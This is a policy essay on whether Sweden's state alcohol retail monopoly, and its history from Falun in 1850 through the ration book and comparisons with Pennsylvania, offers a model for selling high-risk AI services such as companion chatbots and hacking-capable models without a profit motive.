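# The Swedish alcohol monopoly as a model for selling high-risk AI without a profit motive

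## What Systembolaget is, and the argument for selling AI the same way

Systembolaget is a chain of alcohol shops owned by the Swedish state. Apart from restaurants, bars and a few small producers, no one else in Sweden may sell the public drinks stronger than 3.5 per cent alcohol. The company dates from 1955, and its origins go back to a company in Falun in 1850. Unusually for a shop, it exists to limit the harm its own products cause, and the state forbids it to try to increase sales.

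The same arrangement might suit some kinds of AI. An AI company usually earns more when people use its products more, and some of those products can harm users or give attackers new ways to harm others. A public or non-profit body that gained nothing from extra sales might sell them more carefully. Sweden has tried versions of this with alcohol for well over a century, which provides some evidence, though not about AI itself.

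### The company today

The Swedish government manages its ownership of Systembolaget through the Ministry of Finance. According to Systembolaget's *Responsibility Report 2025*, the company had 452 shops that year, with at least one in every municipality, and 456 agents, often village grocers who hand over orders. Customers made 128 million visits to the shops. Net sales were 39,046 million kronor, including alcohol tax but excluding VAT. The company supplied about 72 per cent of the alcohol that Swedes drank in 2025, according to a preliminary figure from Systembolaget (2026).

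Systembolaget keeps very little of its sales revenue as profit. Net profit fell by 93% in 2025 to 24 million kronor, or 0.06% of sales (BKWine, *Systembolaget's 2025 profit plummets by 93%, with stable sales*). The company blamed higher pay and development costs, and customers' move to weaker drinks, which earn it less. In *Systembolaget*, Karlgren (2026) puts operating profit for January to September 2026 at 165 million kronor, up from 10 million in the same months of 2025.

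Customers must be 20 or older. Staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, and refuse to serve people who are noticeably drunk or seem to be buying for somebody else. Systembolaget reports a 97.8 per cent rate of age checks in 2025 across shops, agents and home deliveries. *Nordic alcohol monopolies* (2025), a study by the World Health Organization's European office, gives the general opening hours as ten to eight on weekdays and ten to three on Saturdays, with shops closed on Sundays.

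Since June 2025, small producers have also been allowed to sell their own drinks on the farm, in a six-year trial. Visitors must first pay for a tour or lecture and can take away only a few bottles. By the end of April 2026, 178 producers held a licence, according to *Övervakning av det svenska detaljhandelsmonopolet för alkoholdrycker* (2026), a report by the Swedish competition authority, Konkurrensverket.

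Systembolaget has four sister monopolies: Vinmonopolet in Norway, Alko in Finland, ÁTVR in Iceland (its shops trade as Vínbúðin) and Rúsdrekkasøla Landsins in the Faroe Islands. Iceland's monopoly starts at 2.25 per cent alcohol, while Finland's covers wine and beer only above 8 per cent. Their rules also change with politics. In July 2026 Alko began opening 35 shops on Sundays under a new law, through which the Finnish government wanted to strengthen the monopoly's position in the market (Demokraatti, *Viinanmyynti vapautui viikonlopuiksi*, 2026).

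### How the rules discourage selling more

According to the Swedish state's owner's directive (Systembolaget, 2022), the company's exclusive right limits harm in two ways. It keeps private profit interests out of the retail trade, and it limits availability, because the company controls shop locations and opening hours and turns away young or drunk customers. The rules on price, promotion and suppliers mostly serve to keep profit interests out.

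Price comes from a formula. Suppliers name the price at which they will sell to Systembolaget, and the company does not bargain. It adds a percentage and a fixed sum per package, then the taxes. Systembolaget works through the example of a 750 ml bottle of wine, at rates slightly lower than today's:

| Step | Kronor |
|---|---|
| Supplier's price | 46.30 |
| General mark-up, 14.7 per cent of that price | 6.81 |
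| Fixed mark-up for a package of wine | 5.40 |
| Alcohol tax | 20.62 |
| VAT, 25 per cent | 19.78 |
| Price on the shelf, rounded | 99 |

Every shop uses the same pricing formula for every brand, so no branch can undercut another or run a special offer. The general mark-up has been 15 per cent since 1 September 2026.

A formula of this kind removes discretion, but Systembolaget still earns more when it sells more. It keeps about 12 kronor on each bottle in the example, and the state collects about 40 kronor in tax. Instructions about aims and pay are supposed to stop the company from trying to sell more. In the financial targets that Systembolaget (2025) publishes, the owner states that the company must never drive increases in volume or turnover. Systembolaget gives no sales targets to its shops or to the operational departments at head office. WHO uses an old term for the principle, "disinterested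 management", meaning that the people who run a shop do not earn more when it sells more.

On the same page of targets, the state also asks for a yearly return on equity of 5 to 15 per cent and a dividend of at least 80 per cent of the profit. So "without a profit motive" slightly overstates the case. The state wants a modest return but forbids one of the usual ways of getting it. In 2025 the return was 1.4 per cent, well below the target.

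Systembolaget raised its mark-ups twice in 2026, and when suppliers complained, it answered that falling sales had made the second rise necessary, Konkurrensverket reports. That rise added between 0.2 and 0.8 per cent to shelf prices. The company also cut working hours equal to 145 full-time jobs over a year, according to Beer News' *Beer grows while Systembolaget shrinks* (2026). A private chain in the same position would probably have tried discounts and advertising as well, but it would also have had to worry about competitors, which Systembolaget does not have. The episode is therefore consistent with both a seller that does not want to expand and an ordinary monopolist that can pass on its costs.

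Systembolaget's difference from a normal shop is easiest to see in how it handles promotion. It offers no deals or bonus schemes, never advertises drinks, and does not use bottle displays to tempt people in from the street. It also does not chill its beer. According to Drinks Intel, the company's reason is that chilling some beers and not others would give the brewers of the cold ones an unfair advantage.

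The system is designed to treat suppliers fairly, partly because EU law requires it. Systembolaget's agreement with the state (*Tillkännagivande av avtal mellan Systembolaget Aktiebolag och staten*, Svensk författningssamling, 2019) bars it from favouring Swedish products. It may choose drinks only for their quality, their particular risks of harm, customer demand and other business reasons. When the company wants a new product for its fixed range, tasters usually try 20 to 30 candidates without knowing the brand or the maker, and the company buys one. A supplier whose product loses can ask for written reasons and appeal to an outside board. Konkurrensverket describes a case in which the board overturned the rejection of ten bids from one supplier because Systembolaget had not judged their quality objectively and openly.

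Two features work in the opposite direction. First, Systembolaget ranks the products in its fixed range by sales twice a year and drops those that sell poorly, so suppliers have good reason to want more sales even if Systembolaget does not. It forbids suppliers to buy up their own products and uses an automatic filter to detect such purchases. Second, the owner's directive requires that customer satisfaction not fall below 80 on an index over time. The company must also report how much alcohol the country drinks, but the directive sets no target for that figure, so the owner can hold the company to a number only on customer satisfaction.

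### One seller, many makers

Systembolaget holds a retail monopoly, which is the exclusive right to sell a product to consumers. Private firms may still make, import and supply the product, and Systembolaget has about 1,290 active suppliers. Under a production monopoly, the state would also control the distilleries and breweries. WHO treats monopoly, licensing and prohibition as the three ways to govern an alcohol market. Under licensing, private firms make and sell alcohol, but they need a permit and must obey its conditions. Prohibition allows no legal sale.

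Public ownership alone does not make a seller cautious. European empires of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries ran monopolies on opium, tobacco and alcohol because they needed the money. A state monopoly still controls the cigarette market in China, where a third of the world's cigarettes are sold. WHO therefore qualifies its support for retail monopolies, saying they reduce harm only if their main aim is health and welfare.

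Under a production monopoly on AI, a state laboratory would train the models. Under licensing, today's companies would keep selling AI but would need permits. A retail monopoly falls between the two: private developers would still build the models, but a single public or non-profit body would buy access from them and decide who gets the risky services, at what price and on what terms.

### Which AI services the argument concerns

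In this argument, a high-risk AI service is one that could foreseeably lead to serious harm if a company sold it to anyone who asked. The harm comes in two forms, and a good way to sell services that risk one form may be useless for services that risk the other.

Use-related harm is harm to users that grows with how much they use a service. One example is dependence on an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. As with drinking, one evening does little harm but years of heavy use may do a lot, and a seller who charges by the message earns the most from the users who find it hardest to stop.

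Misuse harm is harm to others caused by a few users who use a model's capabilities to attack. For example, a customer might use a model that is good at finding software flaws to break into a hospital's computers. How much the average customer uses the model hardly matters, because one buyer can do this damage in an afternoon even if a thousand heavy users all have honest purposes. The closest equivalent to a safeguard against this in a Swedish alcohol shop is the check at the till, where staff look at who is buying. Prices and opening hours are much less relevant.

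### The argument in six premises

Set out in steps, the case for selling high-risk AI through a body like Systembolaget runs as follows.

1. A seller who gains nothing from higher volume sells differently from one who does.
2. Sales systems built on that principle lowered drinking and the harm that comes from it.
3. The missing profit motive is a main reason why they did.
4. Harm from AI responds in the same way as harm from alcohol.
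5. Buyers cannot easily go elsewhere for the same thing.
6. A public or non-profit body could do the job without creating worse dangers.

If all six hold, there is a good case for taking the sale of high-risk AI services away from companies that profit from volume.

Nobody appears to have published this argument about AI, so the six premises are a reconstruction. Others have already argued the part about alcohol. The Swedish state relies on premises 1 and 3 when it names the exclusion of private profit as one of the two ways the monopoly limits harm. Systembolaget tells the public flatly that leaving out the profit motive reduces medical and social problems. WHO defends premise 2 on the ground that drinking rises when governments privatise alcohol sales and falls when they take them over. None of the three is disinterested. The state and the company are defending their own institution, and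 the governments of Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, each of which owns a monopoly, helped pay for the WHO study. Their claims may still be right, but they need support from research that does not start from the monopolies' own account.

The next section tests premise 1 against the history from Falun onwards, looking at who gained from sales once private owners had gone. The section after that covers premise 2 and the evidence on drinking and harm.

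Premise 3 has its own section because the argument can fail there even if the Swedish system worked very well. Systembolaget combines disinterested management with a limited number of shops, short hours, high taxes and a ban on promotions. A parliament could impose all these limits on private shops through licences. If the limits produced the benefits, rather than disinterested management, a government copying Sweden should impose similar limits on AI companies and would not need to replace them.

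Premise 4 takes two sections, one on use-related harm and one on misuse harm, because it could hold for AI companions but not for tools that break into computers. Premise 5, on whether buyers can go elsewhere, looks doubtful for some AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it without going through a seller. Premise 6, on how to set up such a body and what could go wrong, comes last. A single seller of powerful AI that answers to a government would know much more about its customers than a wine shop does, and could harm them more by refusing to serve them.

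## Private profit removed, public revenue kept: from Falun in 1850 to the modern monopolies

Sweden has a long history of taking the sale of spirits away from private owners, but a much shorter history of sellers who gained nothing from selling more, the kind premise 1 concerns. The profit went to towns, county councils, agricultural societies and the national treasury, all of which used it.

British reformers called the Swedish method "disinterested management" or the Gothenburg system. According to Gutzke (2015), in *W. Waters Butler and the Making of a Progressive Brewer in Britain*, those campaigning for it from 1905 included the Liberal MP Thomas Whittaker, Joseph Rowntree and Lady Henry Somerset, former prohibitionists who had settled for less than a ban.

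### The crown distilleries

Sweden's first alcohol monopoly existed largely to raise money. King Gustav III banned household distilling in 1772. In 1775 he made distilling a crown privilege, and in 1776 the state distillery in Stockholm made its first delivery. According to *In Sweden we have a System*, a legal history of the monopoly (Rask, 2025), the crown paid off the building costs in three years and then had a surplus of half a million riksdaler.

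The crown earned this by making its spirits very easy to buy. It set up more than 3,000 official taverns and cellars across the country, with the national coat of arms on their signs. Stockholm had 700 taverns for about 70,000 people, or one per hundred inhabitants, including children. (In 2024 Stockholm County had about two permanent bar licences per thousand residents over 15.) Officials also searched farms for illegal stills, which angered farmers so much that the king feared a revolt and let them distil again in 1787. The last crown distillery closed in 1824. Falun also had a crown distillery. Länsstyrelsen, the county administrative board, records that a consortium leased the building after 1787 and continued distilling there for a time.

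The episode is an imperfect test of the revenue motive, because the crown also wanted to displace home-made spirits, and it had to sell close to its customers to compete with farmhouse stills. Still, public ownership did not hold sales back while the treasury collected the money.

### Falun and Gothenburg

By the middle of the nineteenth century, Swedes could buy brännvin, the local spirit, almost anywhere, and anyone could sell it in quantities of one kanna (2.6 litres) or more. In SCB's *Befallningshavandes ambetsberattelse 1848 1850*, the governor of Falun's county counted 24 legal taverns in its three towns at the end of 1850. He complained that country shopkeepers who stocked brännvin awakened cravings that ruined people's morals and livelihoods.

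Falun was a copper-mining town where miners' widows were allowed to open taverns. According to Falun Municipality's *Systembolaget, Falun sausage and red paint*, one district, Elsborg, filled up with them, and worry about drinking then led to a monopoly that banned private sales. It is less certain who founded the company. Karlgren, writing in a wine encyclopedia, credits miners and adds that the company took over both the sale and the serving of alcohol and spent its profits on charity. The more official histories are vaguer. Thulin (1914), in *Temperance Question*, a chapter of a government handbook, writes only that "as far as is known" the company system began at Falun in 1850. We therefore have a date and an idea from Falun, but little evidence of how a seller without a profit motive behaves.

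A law of January 1855 made the idea easier to copy. It required a licence for selling spirits in small quantities and gave local authorities a say in whether to allow such sales. Licences usually went to the highest bidder at auction, who then had to sell a lot to earn back the fee. But a town could instead give its licences to a single company. Rask notes that the law did not regulate how such a company should be organised or what it should do with its profit.

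Gothenburg used this option in 1865, and other towns copied its company. The company had instructions to run the town's bars without regard to its own profit, solely for the moral and economic benefit of the working class. By 1868 it held every spirits licence in town except those of four "privileged" houses that served better-off customers. In 1874 it also got permission to sell spirits by the bottle.

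The arrangement removed the profit motive for both bar managers and shareholders. Blomquist and von Koch explain in *The Temperance Movement* (1904) that the manager earned a commission on food and soft drinks but nothing on spirits. Shareholders received only ordinary interest on their money, which an 1895 law capped at 5 per cent a year. The surplus went to the municipality, the county council and the local agricultural society, and paid for things including workers' housing and libraries.

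The company did behave differently from an ordinary publican. The law let it serve spirits until ten at night, but it stopped at six in winter and seven in summer. It refused to sell spirits to buyers aged 15 to 18, although the law allowed it. It opened dining rooms that served one glass of spirits with a meal, and seven reading rooms, which had about 300,000 visits a year. According to *The Gothenburg Licensing-System*, a December 1892 article in The Spectator, the company had 21 plain brännvin shops in 1866 and 18 in 1891, although the town's population had grown from 47,000 to 104,000. Similar companies elsewhere often left some of their licences unused.

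The early closing and the age limit are good evidence for premise 1, because the company gave up sales by adopting them and no law required it to. The small number of shops is weaker evidence. A company that owns nearly every bar in town can close one and expect most of its customers to go to another, so even a profit-seeking monopolist might have run only 18 shops.

By 1904 the system covered 87 of Sweden's 92 towns, which Blomquist and von Koch attribute partly to the financial advantages the law gave towns that adopted it. Within those towns it covered only part of the alcohol trade. It excluded beer, and Gothenburg's beer-houses were called "temperance-houses". A company could also pass individual licences on to private sellers for a fee, and many went to wine merchants and restaurateurs. In 1911 Stockholm had 26 company shops, 49 wine merchants and 1,886 grocers who sold wine, mostly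 made from fruit and berries. The companies sold plain brännvin, which poorer people drank, while private merchants kept profiting from the cognac, whisky and imported wine that the upper classes drank.

### How the towns came to want the money

At first the Gothenburg surplus paid for working-class welfare that the town had no legal duty to provide. Before long it went into the town's general fund. Blomquist and von Koch, who favoured the system, called the change a step in the wrong direction, but thought it mattered less than people supposed. They argued that the line between what a town must pay for and what it chooses to pay for is vague, so money from spirits would relieve the town's budget either way.

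This is a sensible point, but it weakens their defence of the system. If a town would have built a library anyway, paying for it from spirits profits leaves more tax money for the roads. The town therefore had a financial interest in the sale of spirits from the beginning, however carefully it labelled the surplus. Moving the money into the general fund only made this easier to see. In this report, the "public revenue motive" means the interest a government or town has in higher sales because it receives the profit or the tax.

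Thulin reports that because towns shared directly in the profits, some applied the system's principles less strictly, and that in various places people opposed or disliked measures that would have cut drinking appreciably. Abuses were most frequent in small communities. Thulin was not hostile to the system, writing in an official handbook and crediting it with real improvements in the bars. Rask also finds that licence fees and company profits became very important to town finances.

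Parliament responded by spreading the money more widely. From 1873 the companies had to hand over everything beyond their reasonable costs to municipalities, county councils and agricultural societies, and to submit to audits. By 1914 every municipality received a share, and one per cent of the revenue went to promoting temperance and dealing with the results of drunkenness.

Pooling profits reduces the amount a town loses by restricting alcohol sales. Suppose that closing the bars an hour earlier would reduce a town's spirits profit by 1,000 kronor. A town that keeps all its profit would lose the full 1,000. If ten towns pooled their profits and shared them equally, the town that closed early would lose only 100 kronor, and the other nine would together lose the remaining 900.

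Swedish politicians argued in these terms at the time. *Bevillnings-Utskottets Betänkande N:o 7*, a parliamentary committee report of 1885, includes an objection from dissenting members to a proposed law of this kind. They pointed out that a municipality could give up the spirits trade completely and still collect its share of the county's profits. They feared that the trade would then concentrate in fewer places, which a temperance reformer might have seen as a reason to vote for the law, and that people elsewhere would be tempted to sell illegally.

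Pooling weakens each town's interest in the revenue, but not that of the public sector as a whole, which still loses the full amount when a national rule reduces sales. Not everyone saw the revenue as a problem. The Norwegian politician Hagbard Berner proposed two spirits monopolies while serving on a customs commission that was discussing a higher spirits duty. He told an economic society in 1889 that profits from bars and shops would go to the municipal treasury, and profits from wholesale to the state (*Brændevinsmonopoler*).

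### The attack of about 1907, and the defence

An English critic, most probably the writer Edwin Pratt, set out the case against the system in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a chapter from about 1907. The critic accepted that the founders had the best motives, but argued that limits on bars mainly led people to buy spirits by the bottle and drink in private, and that the claimed fall in drinking was based on the companies' sales and left out those of private merchants. By then, according to the chapter, the system was mainly a way of securing the profits for public purposes. The "scramble for the profits" had become so acute that both Sweden and Norway had to spread the money over a larger area to give the towns less direct interest in it.

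The figures that The Spectator published allow a partial check. They come from a Mr Mortimer, secretary of the Country Brewers' Society, an English trade body that had sent him to Gothenburg to study the system. Dividing his totals by the town's population gives these rates:

| Gothenburg | Early year | 1891 |
|---|---|---|
| Spirits drunk on the premises, litres per head | 5.5 (1866) | 5.4 |
| Spirits sold for drinking at home, litres per head | 14.7 (1875) | 8.2 |
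| Drunkenness convictions per 1,000 people | 30 (1866) | 44 |

On these numbers, the shift from bar to bottle that the critic described did not happen in Gothenburg before 1891. Drinking on the premises hardly changed, and bottle sales per head fell by more than two fifths. But if the figures leave out private merchants, as the critic said such figures did, part of the fall may only mean that customers had switched to those merchants. Thulin agrees with the critic about the country as a whole, saying that restrictions on bars drove drinkers to the bottle trade and that drunkenness increased in homes and in the streets. Rask describes the bottle trade around 1900 as almost uncontrolled, with fierce competition and plenty of advertising. Some customers illegally clubbed together to buy 250 litres, which counted as wholesale and so needed no licence.

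The rise in convictions is hard to interpret. The Spectator pointed out that the police might have become stricter. It also cited, as some reassurance, Mortimer's statement that about one person in seven had been convicted in a year before the company existed. But the 1866 figure was already about one in 33. Either the rate fell by more than three quarters almost as soon as the company opened, or the "one in seven" figure comes from a considerably earlier year.

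The critic's chapter recommends that Britain study Copenhagen instead, where temperance societies worked with brewers to promote light beer. It also rates English brewers' supervision of their pubs as highly as the Swedish controls. Both views would have suited British brewers. But Thulin, writing for the Swedish state, largely confirms the chapter's points about bottles and money.

Defenders of the system could draw on a large literature. Sigfrid Wieselgren, a Swedish director-general, published several accounts of it, some in French and English. Blomquist and von Koch, writing a few years before the critic, thought its benefits were hard to dispute. Permanent spirits licences in Swedish towns fell from 216 per 100,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 80 in 1900. Between 1880 and 1900, spirits consumption per head fell by about 40 per cent in Stockholm and 45 per cent in Gothenburg.

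But much else changed in the same decades. *Sweden. Its People and its Industry*, the handbook in which their chapter appeared, reports 43,947 places making spirits in 1850 and 590 in 1861, after new taxes and minimum quantities had made household distilling impossible. The tax on a litre of spirits rose from 19 öre to 50 by 1888. Rask also cites better living standards, temperance education and a growing number of total abstainers. More abstainers can lower consumption per head even if those who still drink consume as much as before.

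Thulin and the two earlier writers agree that the system needed a watchful public and local authorities with a strong sense of responsibility to succeed, and that it went wrong where these were missing. It is therefore difficult to credit the lack of a profit motive with more than part of the result.

The companies complained in 1903 that private competitors, driven only by greed, did no more for the public good than the law required. They wanted parliament to stop the old privileged bars from selling spirits to take away, and parliament agreed in 1905. The complaint may have been sincere, but the companies also had a commercial interest in seeing their competitors lose half their trade.

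### The ration book

The Gothenburg system changed who sold alcohol but, apart from rules such as age limits, treated all customers alike. Under the next reform, customers were judged individually. Ivan Bratt, who designed it, was a doctor and later a politician. He wanted a middle way between unregulated sale and the total ban that the temperance movement was demanding. He thought it most important to remove the private profit motive, but he also wanted to stop individual misusers from buying, and he did not believe in rationing everyone else.

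Gothenburg came close to this plan in October 1912. Men over 21 with no official record of drunkenness could get a certificate to buy from one particular shop, which wrote down what they bought. A man who bought more than a certain amount in a month, usually 8 litres, had to explain himself or lose the right to buy. Stockholm followed in 1914 with a company that Bratt founded, but it set a limit in advance of 16 litres a quarter, and customers could soon buy only one litre every five days. A law of 1915 made a purchase book, the *motbok*, compulsory throughout Sweden from 1916. It also divided the country into control areas, so that people could not escape a strict company by buying from a lax one. Wartime shortages then turned control of individuals into rationing for everyone. The permanent law, which took effect in 1919, allowed at most 4 litres of spirits a month, and the maximum fell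 to 3 litres in 1941.

To get a book, a person filled in a long application. The local company looked at the applicant's family, income, taxes and any police or temperance record, decided on an allowance, and assigned a shop. The customer handed over the book at each purchase and the shop entered the amount. Wine was in principle unrationed, but the company could restrict it for people who seemed to be buying it in place of spirits. A customer who wanted more for a birthday or for entertaining had to apply in writing. The usual rules, as Rask gives them, were these:

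| Applicant | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Unmarried man | Book from age 25, at first with 1 litre of spirits a month |
| Married man | Book from age 21 |
| Married woman | No book if her husband had one |
| Unmarried woman | Often 1 or 2 litres a quarter |
| Person convicted of drunkenness | Lost the book for a time |
| Person on poor relief or behind with taxes | Lost the book |
| Pensioner | Often a smaller ration, and no book in an old people's home |

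Restaurants also rationed spirits. The most common limit was 15 centilitres for a man and half that for a woman, served only with cooked food.

Two companies could decide the same application differently, and income and social standing often affected decisions within a single company. As early as 1920, an official temperance committee on which Bratt had sat found that people without a book felt like a social underclass and that the restrictions fell hardest on the poor. The committee's main objection was that the system made spirits more popular. People with little interest in drinking applied for a book because it was available, and customers treated the maximum ration as the normal amount and bought all of it.

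Even with more paperwork, a shop could check only who bought a bottle, not who drank it. People without a ration book of their own committed about three quarters of all drunkenness offences. Vetted access to AI, in which a seller supplies a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, would have the same weakness whenever customers can pass on the system's output.

An official review in 1934 concluded that the book had lastingly reduced consumption. It also concluded that drunkenness offences had fallen faster than bottle sales, which suggested that the book reduced heavy misuse most. But people continued to criticise the book as intrusive and unfair, and to doubt its effect. In 1955 Sweden abolished it and replaced individual control with general rules and public education. Centrum för Näringslivshistoria's *Systembolaget gets new corporate history site* calls the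 book "unfair" and notes that everyone over 21 could now buy beer, wine and spirits. Drinking rose afterwards, as the next section describes.

During the ration-book years Sweden also finished removing private profit from the alcohol trade. A state-controlled company took over wholesale, and from 1919 wine merchants could no longer sell to the public. Private restaurants stayed open, but Thulin describes a cap on what their owners could earn from spirits, so that they had no reason to sell more. The law reserved the profit for the public. Sweden had the most thorough system of disinterested management of any country, yet for about four decades it also kept a file on every buyer. Its politicians evidently did not expect removing the profit motive to be enough.

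### Pennsylvania's liquor shops

Pennsylvania is a useful comparison because its monopoly has no similar tradition of disinterest. The state's Liquor Control Board sells wine and spirits through its own shops, with a fixed mark-up and the same price everywhere, much like Systembolaget. In *Public Monopoly and Economic Efficiency*, Seim and Waldfogel (2013) used the locations of the shops to infer what the board was trying to achieve.

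They obtained every shop's daily sales for 2005 and combined them with census data on the people living nearby. From this they estimated how purchases depend on price, population and distance to a shop, which let them estimate what any other set of shops would sell. To imitate a private market, their program added shops one at a time, each in the most profitable place left, until no further shop could cover its costs. They also calculated which network would earn the most profit and which would produce the greatest total benefit, counting buyers' gains and profit equally.

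| Network | Shops | Bottles sold per day |
|---|---|---|
| The state's actual shops | 621 | 256,502 |
| Private shops, liquor tax unchanged | 1,290 | 301,172 |
| Network with the highest profit | 492 | 269,985 |
| Network with the greatest total benefit | 1,124 | 315,017 |

Drinking was about 15 per cent lower under the monopoly than it would have been with private shops, which a health ministry might welcome. But the number of shops is much closer to the number that would maximise profit than to the number that would maximise total benefit. At normal running costs, a planner would choose 621 shops only if they valued a dollar of profit 5.6 times as much as a dollar of benefit to buyers.

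However, a shop cost the board $1,110 a day to run, about twice the estimate for a private one, mainly because the board employed more people and paid them more. If the board could not avoid those costs, its 621 shops were close to the number a planner who cared about buyers would choose. Seim and Waldfogel prefer another reading, in which the state maximises profit and shares it with its employees. They estimate that each day the employees received $350,000 in pay above the market rate, while the state received $130,000 in profit and $480,000 in liquor tax.

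The simulations hold prices fixed. The measure of total benefit also leaves out the harm that drinking does, so a planner concerned with health would want fewer than 1,124 shops. A cautious public body might have ended up with 621 for its own reasons. The board did pay $185 million into the state's general fund in 2019, according to *Economic Aspects of Liquor Privatization*, a fact sheet from the Commonwealth Foundation, which campaigns to end the monopoly.

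Comparing the study with the crown distilleries shows why it is risky to judge a public seller by its number of outlets. Gustav III wanted revenue and opened thousands of taverns because his customers could distil at home. Pennsylvania also collects revenue from its monopoly but runs few shops, because buyers can't get a bottle of whisky anywhere else in the state. The number of outlets a revenue-seeking monopoly opens depends heavily on its competition. Low sales could equally reflect a concern for health or a wish to save on rent.

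### When a public seller is disinterested

This evidence supports premise 1 fairly well for the people who run the bar. Gothenburg's managers earned nothing on spirits, and their employer closed early and turned young customers away. The premise has had few fair tests for the bodies that own public sellers, because nearly all of them gained from sales in some way. Calling a public body disinterested therefore requires checking where the revenue goes after it leaves the shop.

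Nobody who serves customers or manages a shop should earn more when sales rise. This is the first condition and the easiest to arrange. Systembolaget meets it by setting no sales targets for its shops. Staff can still have another kind of stake, as in Pennsylvania, where well-paid employees benefit from keeping shops open whatever the shops sell.

A cap on the owner's return removes the incentive to sell more only once the company reaches the cap. If the cap is 5 per cent and the company earns 3, shareholders still gain from every extra bottle sold. Systembolaget missed its target for return in 2025, so the Swedish state had something to gain from higher sales that year, and the only restraint was the state's own ban on pursuing them.

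Whoever sets the rules must also be able to do without the money, whether it comes from profit or tax. The Swedish state collects far more in tax on a bottle of wine than Systembolaget keeps. A government that depends on that income has a reason to allow longer opening hours and more shops, even if the company makes no profit. This dependence does not always lead to more drinking, because a government can also raise revenue by increasing the tax, which tends to reduce sales. But the government still has a financial interest in alcohol sales, and a public body's accounts should show how large it is. Pooling the money, as the Swedish parliament did, helps much less when the national government makes the decisions than when towns do.

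The seller also has to cover the whole trade, or private profit continues in the parts it leaves out. The Gothenburg companies controlled the brännvin that working men drank, while merchants and grocers sold other drinks to anyone who could pay.

Even a body that meets all these conditions on paper should have to show it in practice. The most convincing sign is a decision that costs it money and that no law or competitor forced on it, such as Gothenburg's six o'clock closing. A small number of shops does not qualify, as the Pennsylvania case shows. A government that owned shares in AI companies, a proposal discussed in a later section, could be judged the same way, by whether it had ever approved a restriction that lowered the value of those shares.

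## Whether alcohol monopolies reduce drinking and harm

Premise 2 claims that people drink less when a monopoly sells the alcohol, and that less drinking means less harm. Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a government changed its rules and researchers compared drinking before and after, ideally against a place where the rules stayed the same.

Most of these studies measure recorded consumption, the alcohol that appears in official sales figures. Researchers have to estimate unrecorded consumption, such as private imports and home-made spirits, from surveys. A fall in recorded consumption may therefore mean only that people have started buying abroad.

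### The total consumption model

The public health case for a monopoly rests on the total consumption model, the theory that heavy drinking and alcohol-related harm in a population rise and fall with its average consumption. Timbro's *Skål på finska* (2026), a report from a Swedish free-market think tank, describes the model as the basis of alcohol policy in both Sweden and Finland. Short opening hours and a small number of shops inconvenience moderate drinkers as much as heavy ones. If heavy drinkers planned around these limits, a monopoly would protect very few people despite the inconvenience to most of its customers.

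The theory starts from the observation that most people drink less than the average and a few drink far more. Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly*, describe this pattern with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that fits surveys from more than 60 countries. In the version they use, the average determines the whole curve, so if average drinking rises by a tenth, light and heavy drinkers in the model all drink a tenth more.

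The simplest curve of this kind shows why a small rise in average drinking might matter. If drinkers consume an average of *m* litres of pure alcohol a year, the share who drink more than *t* litres is e^(−t/m). Suppose the average is 10 litres and anyone above 30 counts as a heavy drinker. The share of heavy drinkers is e^(−3), or 5.0%. If the average rises by 20% to 12 litres, the share becomes e^(−2.5), or 8.2%, an increase of about 65%.

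The best evidence that harm rises and falls with consumption comes from sudden, very large changes in drinking. Denmark raised its spirits taxes sharply in 1917, and drinking per head fell by about 80% in two years. According to *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research*, Ole-Jørgen Skog used this period to make a very strong case that population drinking affects suicide. The Soviet anti-alcohol campaign of 1985 to 1987 cut estimated consumption by 25%, and deaths fell markedly, especially from alcohol-related causes. Smaller changes show the same pattern. In Sweden between 1987 and 2015, each extra litre of alcohol per person was associated with 17% more deaths from cirrhosis and 10% more assaults.

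One of several objections is that heavy drinkers account for much of the average, so average drinking and heavy drinking will rise and fall together even if moderate drinkers have no influence on heavy ones. In the example above, the top tenth of drinkers consume a third of all the alcohol. A correlation between average drinking and cirrhosis therefore does not prove that a policy that makes moderate drinkers cut down will also make the people at risk drink less.

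The distribution of drinking across the population can also change shape. In Sweden, drinking has fallen among the young and risen among people over 65. The harm per litre varies too. WHO notes that poorer drinkers suffer more harm per litre than richer ones, and a litre of spirits is riskier drunk in one night than spread over a month of dinners.

Finally, some researchers suspect that the effect is asymmetric, because the people who drink more when alcohol becomes easier to buy may not be the people who drink less when it becomes harder. These problems make the model unreliable for estimating how a 3% change in sales would affect the number of deaths, but they don't refute it, and it has a good record when drinking changes a lot.

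### The end of the ration book in 1955

When Sweden abolished the ration book in October 1955, drinking rose by roughly a quarter at first. The state then raised spirits taxes steeply, and much of the increase disappeared. The sociologist Thor Norström concluded in 1987 that the end of rationing had little lasting effect on total consumption but markedly raised deaths from cirrhosis. Heavy drinkers, whom rationing had restricted, drank more, while many others drank less.

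This fits the 1920 temperance committee's complaint that rationing encouraged moderate drinkers to buy more. But it fits poorly with a strict total consumption model, because harm rose much more than average consumption did. Rationing had reduced drinking more among the heaviest drinkers than among moderate ones.

The 1955 reform is of limited use as evidence about monopolies, because the seller was a public body without private profit both before and after it. The reform meant that the seller stopped keeping an account of each customer, and that seems to have mattered a good deal for the heaviest drinkers.

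### Medium-strength beer in grocery shops

In 1969 Finland allowed grocery shops and cafés to sell beer of up to 4.7% alcohol. Total drinking rose by 46%, beer consumption by 125%, and consumption of medium-strength beer by 242%. Consumption of light beer fell by half as customers switched to stronger drinks. As the total consumption model predicted, drinking rose in every group, whatever its age, sex or education, and the increase was largest among people who already drank the most.

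Drinking was already rising in Finland before the law, though more slowly. *Alkoholijuomien kulutus 2025* (Jääskeläinen and Keski-Säntti, 2026), the official Finnish statistics, puts recorded consumption per person over 15 at 2.7 litres in 1960 and 5.8 in 1970. If the 46% jump brought consumption to 5.8 litres, it would have been about 4 litres just before the law, after growing around 5% a year through most of the 1960s. That trend explains only a small part of the jump.

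The law that allowed grocery stores to sell beer also lifted a ban on monopoly shops in the countryside, and the number of Alko shops grew by 22% and of fully licensed restaurants by 46%. Some of the extra drinking must have come from the monopoly's own expansion. The episode is very good evidence that availability affects drinking, but much weaker evidence about who should own the shops.

Sweden let grocers sell medium-strength beer from 1965 to 1977. Alcohol sales in that period were 15% higher than in 1961 to 1965. Parliament then ended grocery sales of the beer, and over the next three years alcohol sales were 15% lower than in 1965 to 1977.

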